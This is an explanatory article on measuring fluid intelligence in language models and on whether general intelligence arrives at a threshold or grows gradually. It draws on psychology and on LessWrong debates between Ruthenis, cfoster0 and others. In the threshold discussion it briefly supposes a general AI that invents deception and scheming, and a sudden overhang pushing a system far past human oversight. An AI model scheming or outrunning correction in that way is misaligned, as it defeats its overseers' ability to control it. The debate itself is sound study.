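# Measuring fluid intelligence in large language models, and whether it grows gradually or by a sudden transition

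## What fluid intelligence is and why it entered the debate on AI risk

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by working out rules and relations, without relying on a learned solution. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, which covers stored knowledge, practised skills and the ability to apply them. Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction in 1943, and his former student John Horn developed it further. Both terms are now used in the debate on AI risk. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous often disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have any fluid intelligence, and whether it will develop gradually or suddenly.

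### Fluid and crystallized intelligence in people

Psychologists already disagreed about how many mental abilities there are when Cattell drew his distinction. In 1904 Charles Spearman inferred a single general factor, g, from the fact that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In 1938 Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities, including verbal fluency, spatial visualization and perceptual speed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that the two accounts are compatible if abilities form a hierarchy, as in the scheme John Carroll published in 1993.

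The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines Carroll's hierarchy with the work of Cattell and Horn, and many modern IQ tests are based on it. It puts narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g, or general intelligence, at the top. The basic version lists ten abilities, of which Hackaday's *Why LLMs Are Less Intelligent Than Crows* (2025) identifies reasoning, acquired knowledge and memory as the most relevant to general intelligence. Fluid reasoning has the symbol Gf and knowledge the symbol Gc. Both are latent abilities, which means psychologists estimate them from test scores because they cannot observe them directly. They give many people many tests, look at which scores rise and fall together, and use factor analysis to estimate the smaller number of abilities that would account for the pattern. Horn accepted Gf and Gc but rejected g, so the model's namesakes disagreed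 about whether general intelligence is a single thing, even in humans.

The best-known evidence that Gf and Gc are different comes from ageing. Fluid ability peaks at around age 27 and then gradually declines. Crystallized ability rises slowly, stays fairly stable across most of adulthood and begins to fall after about 65. The exact ages are uncertain, but a single underlying ability would not easily explain the divergence, because vocabulary and puzzle-solving should then rise and fall together.

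Fluid ability has also proved hard to train. In four experiments with a total of 70 participants, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues found that young adults who practised a demanding memory exercise for about 25 minutes a day, over 8 to 19 days, improved more on a matrix test than a control group. In two later studies, participants got better at the exercise but showed no significant gain in fluid intelligence. A higher score on a practised task is therefore weak evidence of higher ability, in both people and machines.

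Horn had an example of how the two kinds of intelligence can reach the same answer. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x* and write

*x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 = 100,

where *x* cancels out. Horn imagined a boy too young for algebra who notices that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and the other half wear none, they average one shoe each. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so the total must be 100. The algebra is mostly crystallized intelligence and the boy's reasoning mostly fluid, yet an examiner who sees only the number 100 cannot tell them apart.

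### A matrix puzzle, worked through

Psychologists try to get around this by using items that require as little schooling as possible. Raven's Progressive Matrices, one of the most common tests of fluid ability, shows the solver an array of drawings with one missing and a set of options for filling the gap. In an item of this style, the top row of a three-by-three grid might have a circle with one dot inside it, a square with two dots and a triangle with three. The middle row has a square with three dots, a triangle with one and a circle with four. The bottom row has a triangle with two dots, a circle with four, and an empty cell.

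The missing shape is easier to find than the number of dots. Each complete row contains one circle, one square and one triangle, so the missing shape is a square. The top row (1, 2, 3) suggests that each cell has one more dot than the cell before it, but the middle row (3, 1, 4) rules that out. A solver who drops that idea may see that the third cell has as many dots as the first two combined (1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4). The bottom row then gives 2 + 4 = 6, so the answer is a square with six dots.

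A good set of candidate answers would include a triangle with six dots, for people who found only the rule about dots, and a square with five, for people who read down the last column (3, 4) and added one. The solver can reject that shortcut because the other two columns, 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 4, don't increase by one at each step.

The puzzle requires almost no knowledge beyond counting, adding and recognising shapes. A solver new to the format must propose a rule, test it against the other rows, give it up if it fails and hold two rules in mind at once. Having to hold two rules in mind is one reason psychologists find fluid intelligence so closely related to working memory. Someone who has worked through several hundred matrices knows that test-makers often use sums, progressions and one-of-each patterns, and can reach the same answer by checking each in turn, with much less fluid reasoning.

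### How language models learn and answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. When pretraining ends, the vocabulary, facts and worked solutions the model has retained are in its weights. The weights ordinarily stay fixed when people later use the model.

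A model can learn a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a user might list five invented nouns with their invented plurals and ask for the plural of a sixth. The pattern appears only in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

More recently, developers have added a training stage to produce reasoning models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, teaches it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Such a model can use more or less computation while answering a question, which is called test-time compute. According to one commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning for each grid puzzle in a test that people can mostly solve at a glance.

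Some writers on AI roughly equate crystallized intelligence with what a model's weights hold, and fluid intelligence with the thinking it does on the spot. This mapping is useful but inexact. Another commenter on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggested that training on varied tasks also crystallizes heuristics for exploring a problem and for updating on what the prompt contains. If so, a long chain of thought may itself be a practised routine, like the veteran's checklist for matrices.

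### Why the distinction is harder to apply to a model

A psychologist can keep a test item new by keeping it out of circulation. That is much harder with a large language model, because its training data include a large share of what people have written and may contain published test items, puzzle books, answer keys and long forum threads on how to solve such puzzles. Researchers use "contamination" to mean the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Developers can search for exact copies, but close variants are harder to deal with because there is no agreed measure of how similar a puzzle can be to an old one and still count as new.

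Early results from language models were hard to interpret, although few psychologists would have hesitated over what the same answers meant from a person. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes how the psychologist Taylor Webb tried abstract problems of the kind found in IQ tests on OpenAI's GPT-3 in early 2022. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next word, yet it answered many of the problems correctly, and Webb said he was "really shocked". He and his colleagues later reported that GPT-3 did better than people on a text version of Raven's matrices, but a critic replied that the text version was not comparable to the original in structure and complexity.

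Inferences that work for people also fail for models. Horn thought that people develop crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to experience. Someone with wide knowledge has usually done a good deal of reasoning to get it, so their knowledge is some evidence of reasoning ability. A model, however, gets its knowledge from reasoning that other people did. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives an example of the resulting error. Its author once thought that human-level scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, would mean human-level general intelligence, but then saw models do very well on the SAT while staying mediocre at many other tasks.

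This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. An IQ test can stand in for a wide range of abilities because those abilities are correlated in humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts no such pattern in AI, where a system can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and can show striking insight yet make errors that few people would make. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence, human or artificial, as the maximal capacity to complete novel goals. They expect current ways of training and testing AI to yield artificial achievement or expertise instead. On their definition, a model could get the top score on every familiar exam without showing whether it is intelligent.

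### The question as a commenter put it in 2023

The distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence entered the debate on AI risk through LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that general intelligence is binary, so that a system either is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to find its way in any environment as humans can, or is not. In his view, language models were not AGIs and had plenty of crystallized intelligence but "zero fluid intelligence".

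Whether he is right matters greatly for AI safety. If generality arrives all at once, safety methods developed on earlier systems may fail just when a system becomes dangerous, and there may be no second attempt. If it grows gradually, researchers can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems. A commenter on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* noted that a team at Google DeepMind had already endorsed a safety approach that assumes general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps.

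A commenter on Ruthenis's post asked whether measuring the fluid intelligence of language models might test his view. The commenter predicted that a good test would show that models at the time had modest amounts of it, and that its growth would look more like continuous improvement than a leap from nothing to human level. But the commenter was unsure whether anyone could realistically make a measure good enough to settle the matter.

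The prediction has two parts, and one could be true without the other. Models might have had no fluid intelligence in 2023 and then gained it smoothly, or they might have had a little and then jumped. Both sides had doubts about testing. Ruthenis thought it very difficult to tell from the outside whether a system below superhuman level has general intelligence, and he put the chance that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, already had it in some weak form at under 2%. The difficulty was partly that the two sides had different things in mind. Ruthenis was looking for a mechanism that is either present or absent. Another participant proposed using existing tests, on which more fluid intelligence means noticing patterns earlier and taking fewer useless steps. Measured that way, fluid intelligence comes in degrees almost by definition. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, François Chollet,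 the designer of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, wrote that passing the first version shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", a phrase that fits both views.

Three views have come out of this argument:

- The threshold view is that general intelligence is something a system has or lacks, so that it arrives by a sudden transition.
- The gradual view is that models already have some fluid intelligence and that it grows by degrees.
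- The substitution view is that enough crystallized intelligence can do most of the work of fluid intelligence, whether or not a model ever has much of the latter.

A high test score is compatible with all three, so how a model got the score matters more than the score itself. The most useful detail is how much the test items differed from anything in the training data. It also helps to know whether the score holds after changes that would not trouble someone who had grasped the rule, such as new symbols or a new layout. The amount of search matters too, because a model that tries thousands of possibilities to solve a puzzle has done something different from a person who sees the rule after two wrong guesses, even if both reach the same answer.

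A discontinuity is a gain between successive measurements that would have taken much longer on the earlier trend. A discontinuity on one test may come from a change in the training data, the scoring, or the harness, which is the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. Discontinuities at about the same time on several tests with little in common would be much stronger evidence for the threshold view. A smooth rise in an average over many tests can also mislead, because most of those tests reward knowledge, and the average could rise steadily while fluid intelligence stayed flat or jumped.

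## The view that general intelligence arrives at a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis attributes to the threshold view the pessimism that he and a few other researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, share about making advanced AI safe. They are much more pessimistic than the major AI companies, though he warns that the other researchers might not accept his framing. On this view, a system with general intelligence works differently from every system before it. In 2023 Ruthenis also held that a system without general intelligence could never be truly transformative, a claim he later softened.

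### Two analogies and a definition

Ruthenis concedes that human thinking looks messy and that it may seem odd to expect a single principle underneath, but he offers two analogies to make the idea less odd. The first is Turing completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this cannot, however fast it runs, which shows that an important capability can be all-or-nothing. The second is probability theory. A short list of reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty is enough to fix the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly has to follow them. This suggests that mathematics may leave only one way to implement a capability. The analogies do not establish whether general intelligence is like either of these cases.

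Ruthenis thinks so because people seem able to understand any kind of system. They treat a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market, and then reason about the strategy or market by its own rules. He thinks that with pen and paper to supplement their working memory, people could in principle model anything that mathematics can describe. He also thinks any agent smaller than the world it lives in needs this ability, because it must rely on compact summaries of its surroundings and can't know in advance what the next useful summary will look like.

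Ruthenis gives his most precise definition in the comments under the post, where he describes general intelligence as a planning algorithm that can use any concept the system has just built, without needing practice first. He expects that someone who forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, heard the rules again and had an hour to think would easily beat a machine that moves at random. They might play some practice games in their head, but he thinks they would start by looking over the rules and noticing that the centre square is a good one to take. This ability is close to what psychologists call fluid intelligence, but Ruthenis also claims that a single algorithm is responsible for it.

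### A language model as a tree of modules

The language models of 2023 could already do something that looked similar. Ruthenis gives the example of telling a model that an invented variable, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and asking it for 3 + vulpnftj. Models answer 2, although their training data is very unlikely to have used that string as a variable. He thinks a model contains something like a ready-made arithmetic routine, with one slot for a variable's name and another for its value, and fills the slots as it reads the prompt. On this account, the model learns something from the prompt, but only in a way that its training had prepared it for.

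Ruthenis suspects that models do everything like this. He pictures a tree of modules, with "learn the name of a variable" near the bottom. Above it are modules for solving arithmetic equations, then equations of any kind, and, much higher up, a module for mathematical reasoning in general, which has slots that whole lower modules can fill. Neighbouring trees cover philosophy, physics and literary analysis. If a user asks for thoughts on the meaning of life in the manner of Genghis Khan, the model combines what it has stored about him with what it has stored about thirteenth-century philosophy. So many combinations are possible that they cover almost any prompt. But only gradient descent can add a module, so the model gains no new ones after training ends. This is what he meant by crystallized intelligence without any fluid intelligence.

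He admits that slots generalise. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may well cope with the next one, and a large enough tree would amount to full general intelligence. He calls this a "ruinously inefficient" way to get there.

Ruthenis reached this picture by assuming that models have no general intelligence and asking how they could still behave as they do. He did not look inside a model, so the tree shows that their behaviour is compatible with his view but isn't evidence for it. One commenter pointed to papers suggesting that general learning algorithms emerge inside language models and drive in-context learning. Ruthenis replied that the papers probably don't mean what they seem to, though he granted that the idea had "a spooky vibe".

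### Two discontinuities

Ruthenis doesn't expect anyone to notice when a system crosses the threshold. He thinks the mechanism changes abruptly when training finishes assembling the core of general intelligence, and that a visible jump in capability comes later. He compares the change to grokking, in which a network abruptly improves after a long build-up. Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they started civilization. A new core might likewise have little effect at first, because it has little computation to work with or because the system seldom uses it, overrides it with old habits or directs it badly.

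A weak general intelligence of this kind would look from outside like a very good system with no general intelligence at all. Nearly all of its behaviour would still come from learned heuristics, and Ruthenis calls the core's contribution "a rounding error". Researchers who experimented on the system would mostly learn about the heuristics. Inventing a new game for it would not settle the matter, because the game might be so close to two familiar ones that a blend of their strategies is enough. Asking it to found a new science would settle it, but he thinks only a strongly superintelligent system could do that, and by then the test would come too late. (He later sketched a test between these extremes, based on withholding known discoveries.)

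The gap between the two discontinuities could also be very short. Developers had not trained the models of 2023 to pursue goals across many situations, yet in Ruthenis's terms those models had instincts far more advanced than any animal's. If someone found a way to encourage general intelligence even slightly, the first system to have it would get far more computation and training than it needed. He calls this an "agency overhang". Both discontinuities might then occur within a few steps of a single training run.

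This makes the threshold view hard to test with scores alone. Scores will leap if the gap is short, but if it is long they will climb gradually as the core gains influence, which the gradual view also predicts. A smooth rise therefore doesn't rule out a threshold in the underlying mechanism. Ruthenis proposes interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, but says the necessary tools don't exist yet. Another commenter asked why, if the jump might end below human level, researchers couldn't study the weak system and correct their mistakes. Ruthenis thought they could in theory, but he expected that in practice they would keep training until the system was well past human level, because they would see no sign that they should stop.

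He was almost certain that GPT-4 lacked fluid intelligence, and also that transformers, the network design behind today's language models, could in principle implement general intelligence. He was less sure, at about 70%, that existing training methods or obvious tweaks to them would fail to produce it. He expected AGI to need a breakthrough about as large as the invention of the transformer, and to arrive soon after that breakthrough. Barring heavy regulation or a nuclear war, he expected AGI in less than ten years, before about 2033.

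One commenter thought that if so much work had produced no fluid intelligence, decades more might be needed. Ruthenis answered with the example of a technology that needs ten components, nine of which engineers already know how to build. The commenter replied that the last component might be harder than the others, or might turn out to be many components. This objection is fair, and Ruthenis conceded that the analogy was underspecified. He relied instead on his impression that GPT-4 was almost there, but the commenter thought it might seem that way because it already had some fluid intelligence.

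### The argument over Turing completeness

The commenter cfoster0 raised the longest challenge, pointing out that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, is Turing-complete, and so are computers with only one instruction. For practical purposes, there is no higher level to reach. If general intelligence works the same way, the neural networks of 1995 may already have had it, and progress since then has come from something else. cfoster0 asked what Ruthenis would expect to see in that case, and what he would expect if there were no threshold.

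Ruthenis argued that without a threshold, some animals should have abilities that people cannot make sense of. Octopuses, for example, might often succeed through sequences of actions that no human could explain. He also argued that if the threshold were very low, the last century's symbolic AI, built from hand-written rules, should have worked. cfoster0 replied that it did work. Proof assistants, planning algorithms and high-level programming languages all came from it, and people redrew the boundaries of "AI" once they had automated each task. A low threshold also doesn't make useful abilities easy to achieve, just as the universality of Rule 110 doesn't make it easy to program.

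cfoster0 then asked where the threshold was supposed to be. If it is in a system's architecture, computers passed it decades ago. General-purpose problem-solving algorithms also exist, but they are inefficient. What a system has learned makes an enormous difference, but that builds up continuously. cfoster0 thought this was the difference between humans and other animals, because language and culture let people pool what they learn over generations.

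In reply, Ruthenis divided general intelligence into two parts. A system needs a way to represent any environment, which requires Turing completeness, and a planner that can use whatever the system represents. Without the planner, a mind would have no use for a concept it had just invented. He thinks the planner is all-or-nothing because it depends on Turing completeness, which is also all-or-nothing. An animal has to taste a new fruit, and learns what it is and whether it's good at the same time, whereas a person can start planning as soon as they hear the rules of an unfamiliar game.

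But planning over arbitrary models has a long history. AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, plans with every computable model of its environment, which appears to meet both of Ruthenis's conditions. To cfoster0's knowledge, neither AIXI nor its practical approximations had improved results nearly as much as other changes to AI systems. cfoster0 also thought that animals already plan with abstractions they have learned. Animals can't be told the rules of a game because they have no language, so this inability is weak evidence that they lack a planner.

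cfoster0 asked why anyone should add a binary property to the explanation of the gap between humans and animals when language and culture would be enough. Ruthenis answered that the two explanations are the same, because a species could not have language or culture without the property. They did not resolve the disagreement. Ruthenis suggested that they might need mathematical frameworks and experiments to make any progress, and cfoster0 agreed that the question was ultimately empirical.

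cfoster0's argument about the analogy with Turing completeness is stronger than Ruthenis's. Turing completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. Ruthenis needs a property that lets a system with limited time and memory find good plans quickly, and quickness comes in degrees. Language may still require a universal planner, but that is a claim about minds and brains, which the analogy can't support. Another commenter also had trouble treating general intelligence as binary, alternating between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and language models do.

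A model could cross a real threshold without a sudden gain in ability. One participant accepted that universality is binary but expected the properties behind it, such as the complexity and generality of a model's heuristics, to grow fairly continuously. Ruthenis thought that crossing the threshold would start a new feedback loop, because a system that can build on its own abstractions no longer needs outside signals to improve. The other participant answered that AI research already has feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason to expect the new one to be much stronger.

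Smooth growth can also end in a jump. A different commenter compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series,

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a*/(1 − *r*), for *r* between 0 and 1.

When *r* is 0.5, the sum is 2*a*. It rises to 5*a* at 0.8 and 10*a* at 0.9, and at 1 it has no limit. This seems a better model than a switch because it allows GPT-4 to score above zero. Unlike a switch, it also predicts that growth will accelerate well before the threshold, since moving *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.5*a*, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5*a*.

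### What its defenders wrote in 2025 and 2026

Later models did not change Ruthenis's mind. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, from December 2023, argues that studies of existing systems conflict less with the pessimistic view than people suppose, because the studies and the view are about different things. *A Bear Case*, published on 5 March 2025, predicts that no known way of improving language models will lead to AGI. In it, Ruthenis describes the models as competent at separate problems whose solutions were in the training data, and at problems very close to each of those. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at fixed tasks but to generalise poorly beyond domains where answers are easy to check. He thought someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and estimated that AGI was roughly 5 to 15 years away, which is later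 than he had estimated in 2023.

Some of these predictions were specific enough to check. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. But he meant a much larger model, and he already suspected that OpenAI would give the name to something else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, judged GPT-5 an incremental step from OpenAI's o3 and a very large one from the original GPT-4. He also thought it obvious that GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, so its release was weak evidence about what a bigger model would do.

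In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis also wrote that the rest of his predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics. One critic summed up his other conditions for changing his mind as a model that finishes a Pokémon game on the first attempt, solves coding or makes human decision-makers superfluous, and complained that such a model would practically be AGI already. Someone else defended the list because researchers have often thought a task such as chess required general intelligence, and then a narrow program did it.

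In a September 2025 comment under Zvi's post, Ruthenis wrote that o3, which he had been using for mathematical research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which he had been using for coding, had both fallen short of his expectations in agency and understanding. He was now "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever" and saw no reason to put them on a "sliding scale" towards it. Even so, he gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which language models transform the world or destroy humanity.

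To explain how both could be true, he imagined an infinitely large flowchart that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It would behave exactly like a general intelligence without being structured like one. A finite flowchart only approximates that behaviour, and the approximation quickly gets worse as the flowchart shrinks. He sees language models as the same kind of approximation, and compares them to Cyc, a project that spent about $200 million and 2,000 person-years writing down common-sense knowledge by hand. He doubts whether anyone can afford to build a big enough approximation.

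This is a change from 2023, when he said that only a true general intelligence could be transformative. The threshold he defends now is mainly about internal structure, so a high score on a test of new problems would not refute his view. The change also makes the threshold less useful for judging danger, because by his own estimate a system that never crosses it could still kill everyone.

In 2023 Ruthenis cited as evidence that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs and that their ideas felt "stale". That is harder to say since March 2026, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Knuth called it a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Ruthenis's framework allows for such a case, because he had argued that a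 model can make a small discovery by connecting known ideas that no single person knows together. But if every discovery can count as a connection between known ideas, the earlier lack of discoveries was never much evidence for his view.

Others who think an ingredient is missing are now more specific about what it is, usually naming continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training ends. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people. In reply to a commenter, he wrote that a model inferring from its prompt can only choose among hypotheses it can represent, and that the right one is far outside that range however long the prompt. He left open whether some other system built around a language model could learn continually, but said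 the learning would then come from code that keeps collecting data and retraining the model. Byrnes doubts that developers can turn their current post-training methods into such a system, but his argument about imitation doesn't depend on that.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and he could not see why people who expect such models soon are also enthusiastic about it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's concern about continual learning, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the problem may be easier than it looks. Amodei's colleague Sholto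 Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

None of this requires a threshold, since engineers could add continual learning gradually, with each version retaining a little more than the last. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also thinks the field lacks basic insights. Yet in an exchange that Zvi quotes, he put AGI 8 to 15 years away and said that solutions might take a while to roll out.

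Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues that even if AI still lacks an ingredient needed for general intelligence, this may not delay it by much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The rule is crude, and the argument holds only if one advance of that size would be enough.

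Alexander and Ruthenis agree that a great deal of computing power would already be available for a new method. Alexander expects AI companies to use it to continue from where language models had stalled, at about the same pace as before, while Ruthenis expects it to push the first general system far past human level almost at once.

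## The view that fluid intelligence grows gradually

The main reason to believe in a threshold is the gap between humans and other animals, so defenders of the gradual view need another explanation for that gap. In the comments under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, cfoster0 attributed it to language and culture, and wrote that there is no binary intelligence property "left for us to unlock". cfoster0 thought the dispute went back to the economist Robin Hanson's posts about "foom", a sudden leap by an AI far beyond human ability, and recommended Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* as a statement of the gradual view.

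### Culture instead of a new faculty

Other animals remember what happens to them, pursue goals, try new strategies and learn by watching each other. cfoster0 concluded that they probably learn in much the same way as people, though their brains may have less capacity. Once humans acquired language, what one person learned could outlast them, and each generation started with more concepts and better tools than the last. A very large gap between humans and other animals could therefore open without any change in the underlying method of learning.

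cfoster0 also used this to answer Ruthenis's argument that people can make sense of any animal's behaviour. Animals and the universe as a whole were at first as incomprehensible to humans as to other species. People came to understand them by pooling observations over a long time and building scientific instruments and better mental models. Even now, a person who understands 16-dimensional space can't picture it, and some computer programs handle it more reliably.

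The commenter who had trouble treating general intelligence as binary made a similar case from two books by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, *The Secret of Our Success* and *The WEIRDest People in the World*. The commenter took the books to suggest that humans have slowly built up their ability to handle abstract problems. A couple of million years ago, our ancestors had enough language for a somewhat wider range of mental tasks than other apes. Writing and new concepts such as the Turing machine widened the range further. The commenter also saw weaker versions of abstract thought in other mammals and would be surprised if humans had reached the limit.

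Ruthenis conceded that many animals might already have the algorithm for general intelligence and be running it with less impressive knowledge, because a weak general intelligence is so hard to distinguish from very good instincts. This weakens his case, because if they do have it, the threshold was crossed long ago and accumulated knowledge explains the human lead. He still maintained that only people can plan with a concept they have just heard described, and that language would be useless to a species that couldn't.

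Language models are hard to reconcile with that last claim. cfoster0 pointed out that they appear to have language without a universal planner. Ruthenis replied that they only appear to communicate, using nothing but reflexes. This reply preserves his claim, but it means that no conversation could show whether a system has real language.

The cultural argument gives a better reason to doubt that a threshold is needed than to believe that fluid intelligence grows. Someone who learns what a Turing machine is can solve problems they couldn't before, but they have gained crystallized intelligence and may be no better at problems to which it doesn't apply. The argument also gives no direct reason to expect slow progress in AI. Culture accumulated slowly because people had to discover everything first and then teach it, whereas a language model takes in much of the written result in one training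 run. cfoster0 offered a different reassurance, which was that changes in what a system has learned depend on its data and training process. AI researchers are already used to supervising both, so cfoster0 asked why such changes should surprise them.

### Abilities built piece by piece

The second argument comes from the history of AI. cfoster0 argues that mathematics, planning, strategic games, understanding language and making art all turned out to be decomposable, like any other technology, although people once thought each required some core of generality. After decades of such results, cfoster0 thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect the next ability to be different.

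General-purpose strategies exist, but they are so abstract that adopting one achieves little. cfoster0 described one of them, the scientific method, as an elaboration of planning with a learned model of the world, which is itself an elaboration of trial and error. A chemist who knows the scientific method still has to learn which catalyst to try, and most improvement comes from slowly accumulating such details.

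The record fits the threshold view almost as well, because Ruthenis's tree of modules could also acquire skills one at a time. The two views lead to different predictions about original work. Ruthenis argued that an AI can't safely specialize in mathematics, because its fields deal with very different kinds of object, and a system able to invent a new field would also have the machinery to invent deception and scheming. A system that did original mathematics in many fields but remained incapable elsewhere would therefore be evidence against his view, while another chess program or translator would not.

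One commenter suggested that gradient descent on a large neural network is already a general learner. It works on a wide variety of problems and improves as developers add data and layers. It is a weak kind of general intelligence, but it comes in degrees. The commenter added that researchers had found structures resembling gradient descent inside trained transformers, and that even "a sprinkle" of it seemed to help. Ruthenis answered that one should consider the whole training loop, including the data and the reward. If the environment changes much, a person who already understands the new one has to adjust the reward, so the loop isn't general by itself. The commenter doubted that adjusting the reward requires general intelligence.

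Another commenter gave better than even odds that AGI would come from language models with added parts, such as chains of thought, external tools and a memory for past episodes. Such a system could read about an unfamiliar subject on the web, experiment, store what it learned and later use those records to retrain the model, much as people turn knowledge into skill. He expected the transition to full generality to be slow and to take place largely in readable English, which would give developers several chances to correct mistakes. He wrote this in spring 2023, about a month after the first popular programs appeared that let a language model act in a loop, and he called his expectations entirely theoretical.

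### A binary property with smooth causes

One participant accepted that universality (the capacity to model any environment) is binary, but expected the properties behind it to grow fairly continuously. The participant thought that active adaptability and goal-directedness, which Ruthenis had also tied to general intelligence, would probably increase continuously too.

The participant expected no jump in capability when a system becomes universal, and thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal. Similarly, a business is either profitable or not, but if its revenue and costs change only slightly from week to week, its first profitable week will look much like the one before. The participant also thought the safety problems would not change much in character when systems became universal, so researchers could learn useful lessons from systems that had not yet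 reached that point.

Ruthenis answered that a system past the line would have a new, self-sustaining feedback loop, in which it could use each concept it formed to form another. He expected this to become the system's main way of thinking and to change how it works internally.

The participant doubted that this loop would be much stronger than the ones AI research already has, and also noticed that the argument had changed. A new feedback loop makes the *rate* of improvement jump, but capability itself still grows continuously. Suppose a system improves by one unit a month before crossing the line and by three a month afterward. In the first month it gains only two extra units, but after a year it has gained 36 units instead of 12. The participant conceded that a large enough change in the rate would have many of the same consequences as a jump in capability.

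The strength of the new loop would depend on how much a system could learn by thinking alone. Ruthenis assumed that existing scientific data determine some undiscovered laws of physics and methods of engineering, so a superintelligence could work them out faster than people could run experiments. His evidence was protein folding, where narrow AI systems outperform the best hand-designed algorithms. He argued that the better method must have been implicit in data scientists already had.

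The example shows that scientists can leave a lot of information in their data unused. But the systems that found this information were narrow and, by Ruthenis's own account, had no general intelligence, so they are not evidence of what a chain of self-made concepts can achieve. The example fits cfoster0's second argument better, since it is another case of a specialised tool solving a hard problem.

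Another commenter agreed with Ruthenis that there is a threshold but still expected a warning, because a mind just past it might have to build up its own mental tools before it could do much. The commenter compared such a mind to a programming language that is Turing-complete but very awkward to use. They thought that humans are barely past the threshold themselves, and that this is why it takes so many years of education to produce an aeronautical engineer.

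### How a steady rise can run away

Another commenter proposed a geometric series, which totals *a*/(1 − *r*) for *r* below 1 and fits neither camp. It can be applied to feedback in AI research with *a* as an improvement that people make directly. If every improvement leads to another *r* times as large, the total depends on *r* and on the number of rounds so far, counting the first improvement as round one.

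| *r* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0*a* | 2.0*a* | 2*a* |
| 0.8 | 4.5*a* | 5.0*a* | 5*a* |
| 0.9 | 6.5*a* | 9.9*a* | 10*a* |
| 1.0 | 10*a* | 50*a* | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9*a* | 1,164*a* | no limit |

The commenter compared this to a nuclear chain reaction but wasn't sure where criticality, the point at which a reaction just sustains itself, would fit. Criticality corresponds to *r* = 1, where each round adds as much as the one before. The effect of any single improvement dies away if *r* is below 1, while each round adds more than the last if *r* is above 1.

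The total has a ceiling only when *r* is below 1, so *r* = 1 is a true threshold. Yet after ten rounds the total at 1.1 is only about two and a half times the total at 0.9, so someone who compared only the totals might not guess that one of them will grow without limit. The individual rounds show the difference more clearly, since the tenth adds about 2.4*a* at 1.1 and only 0.4*a* at 0.9. After fifty rounds the total at 1.1 is more than a hundred times as large. Ruthenis's self-sustaining system corresponds to an *r* of at least 1. The participant who pointed to existing feedback loops was saying, in effect, that *r* is already above zero and that nobody has shown why it should suddenly rise.

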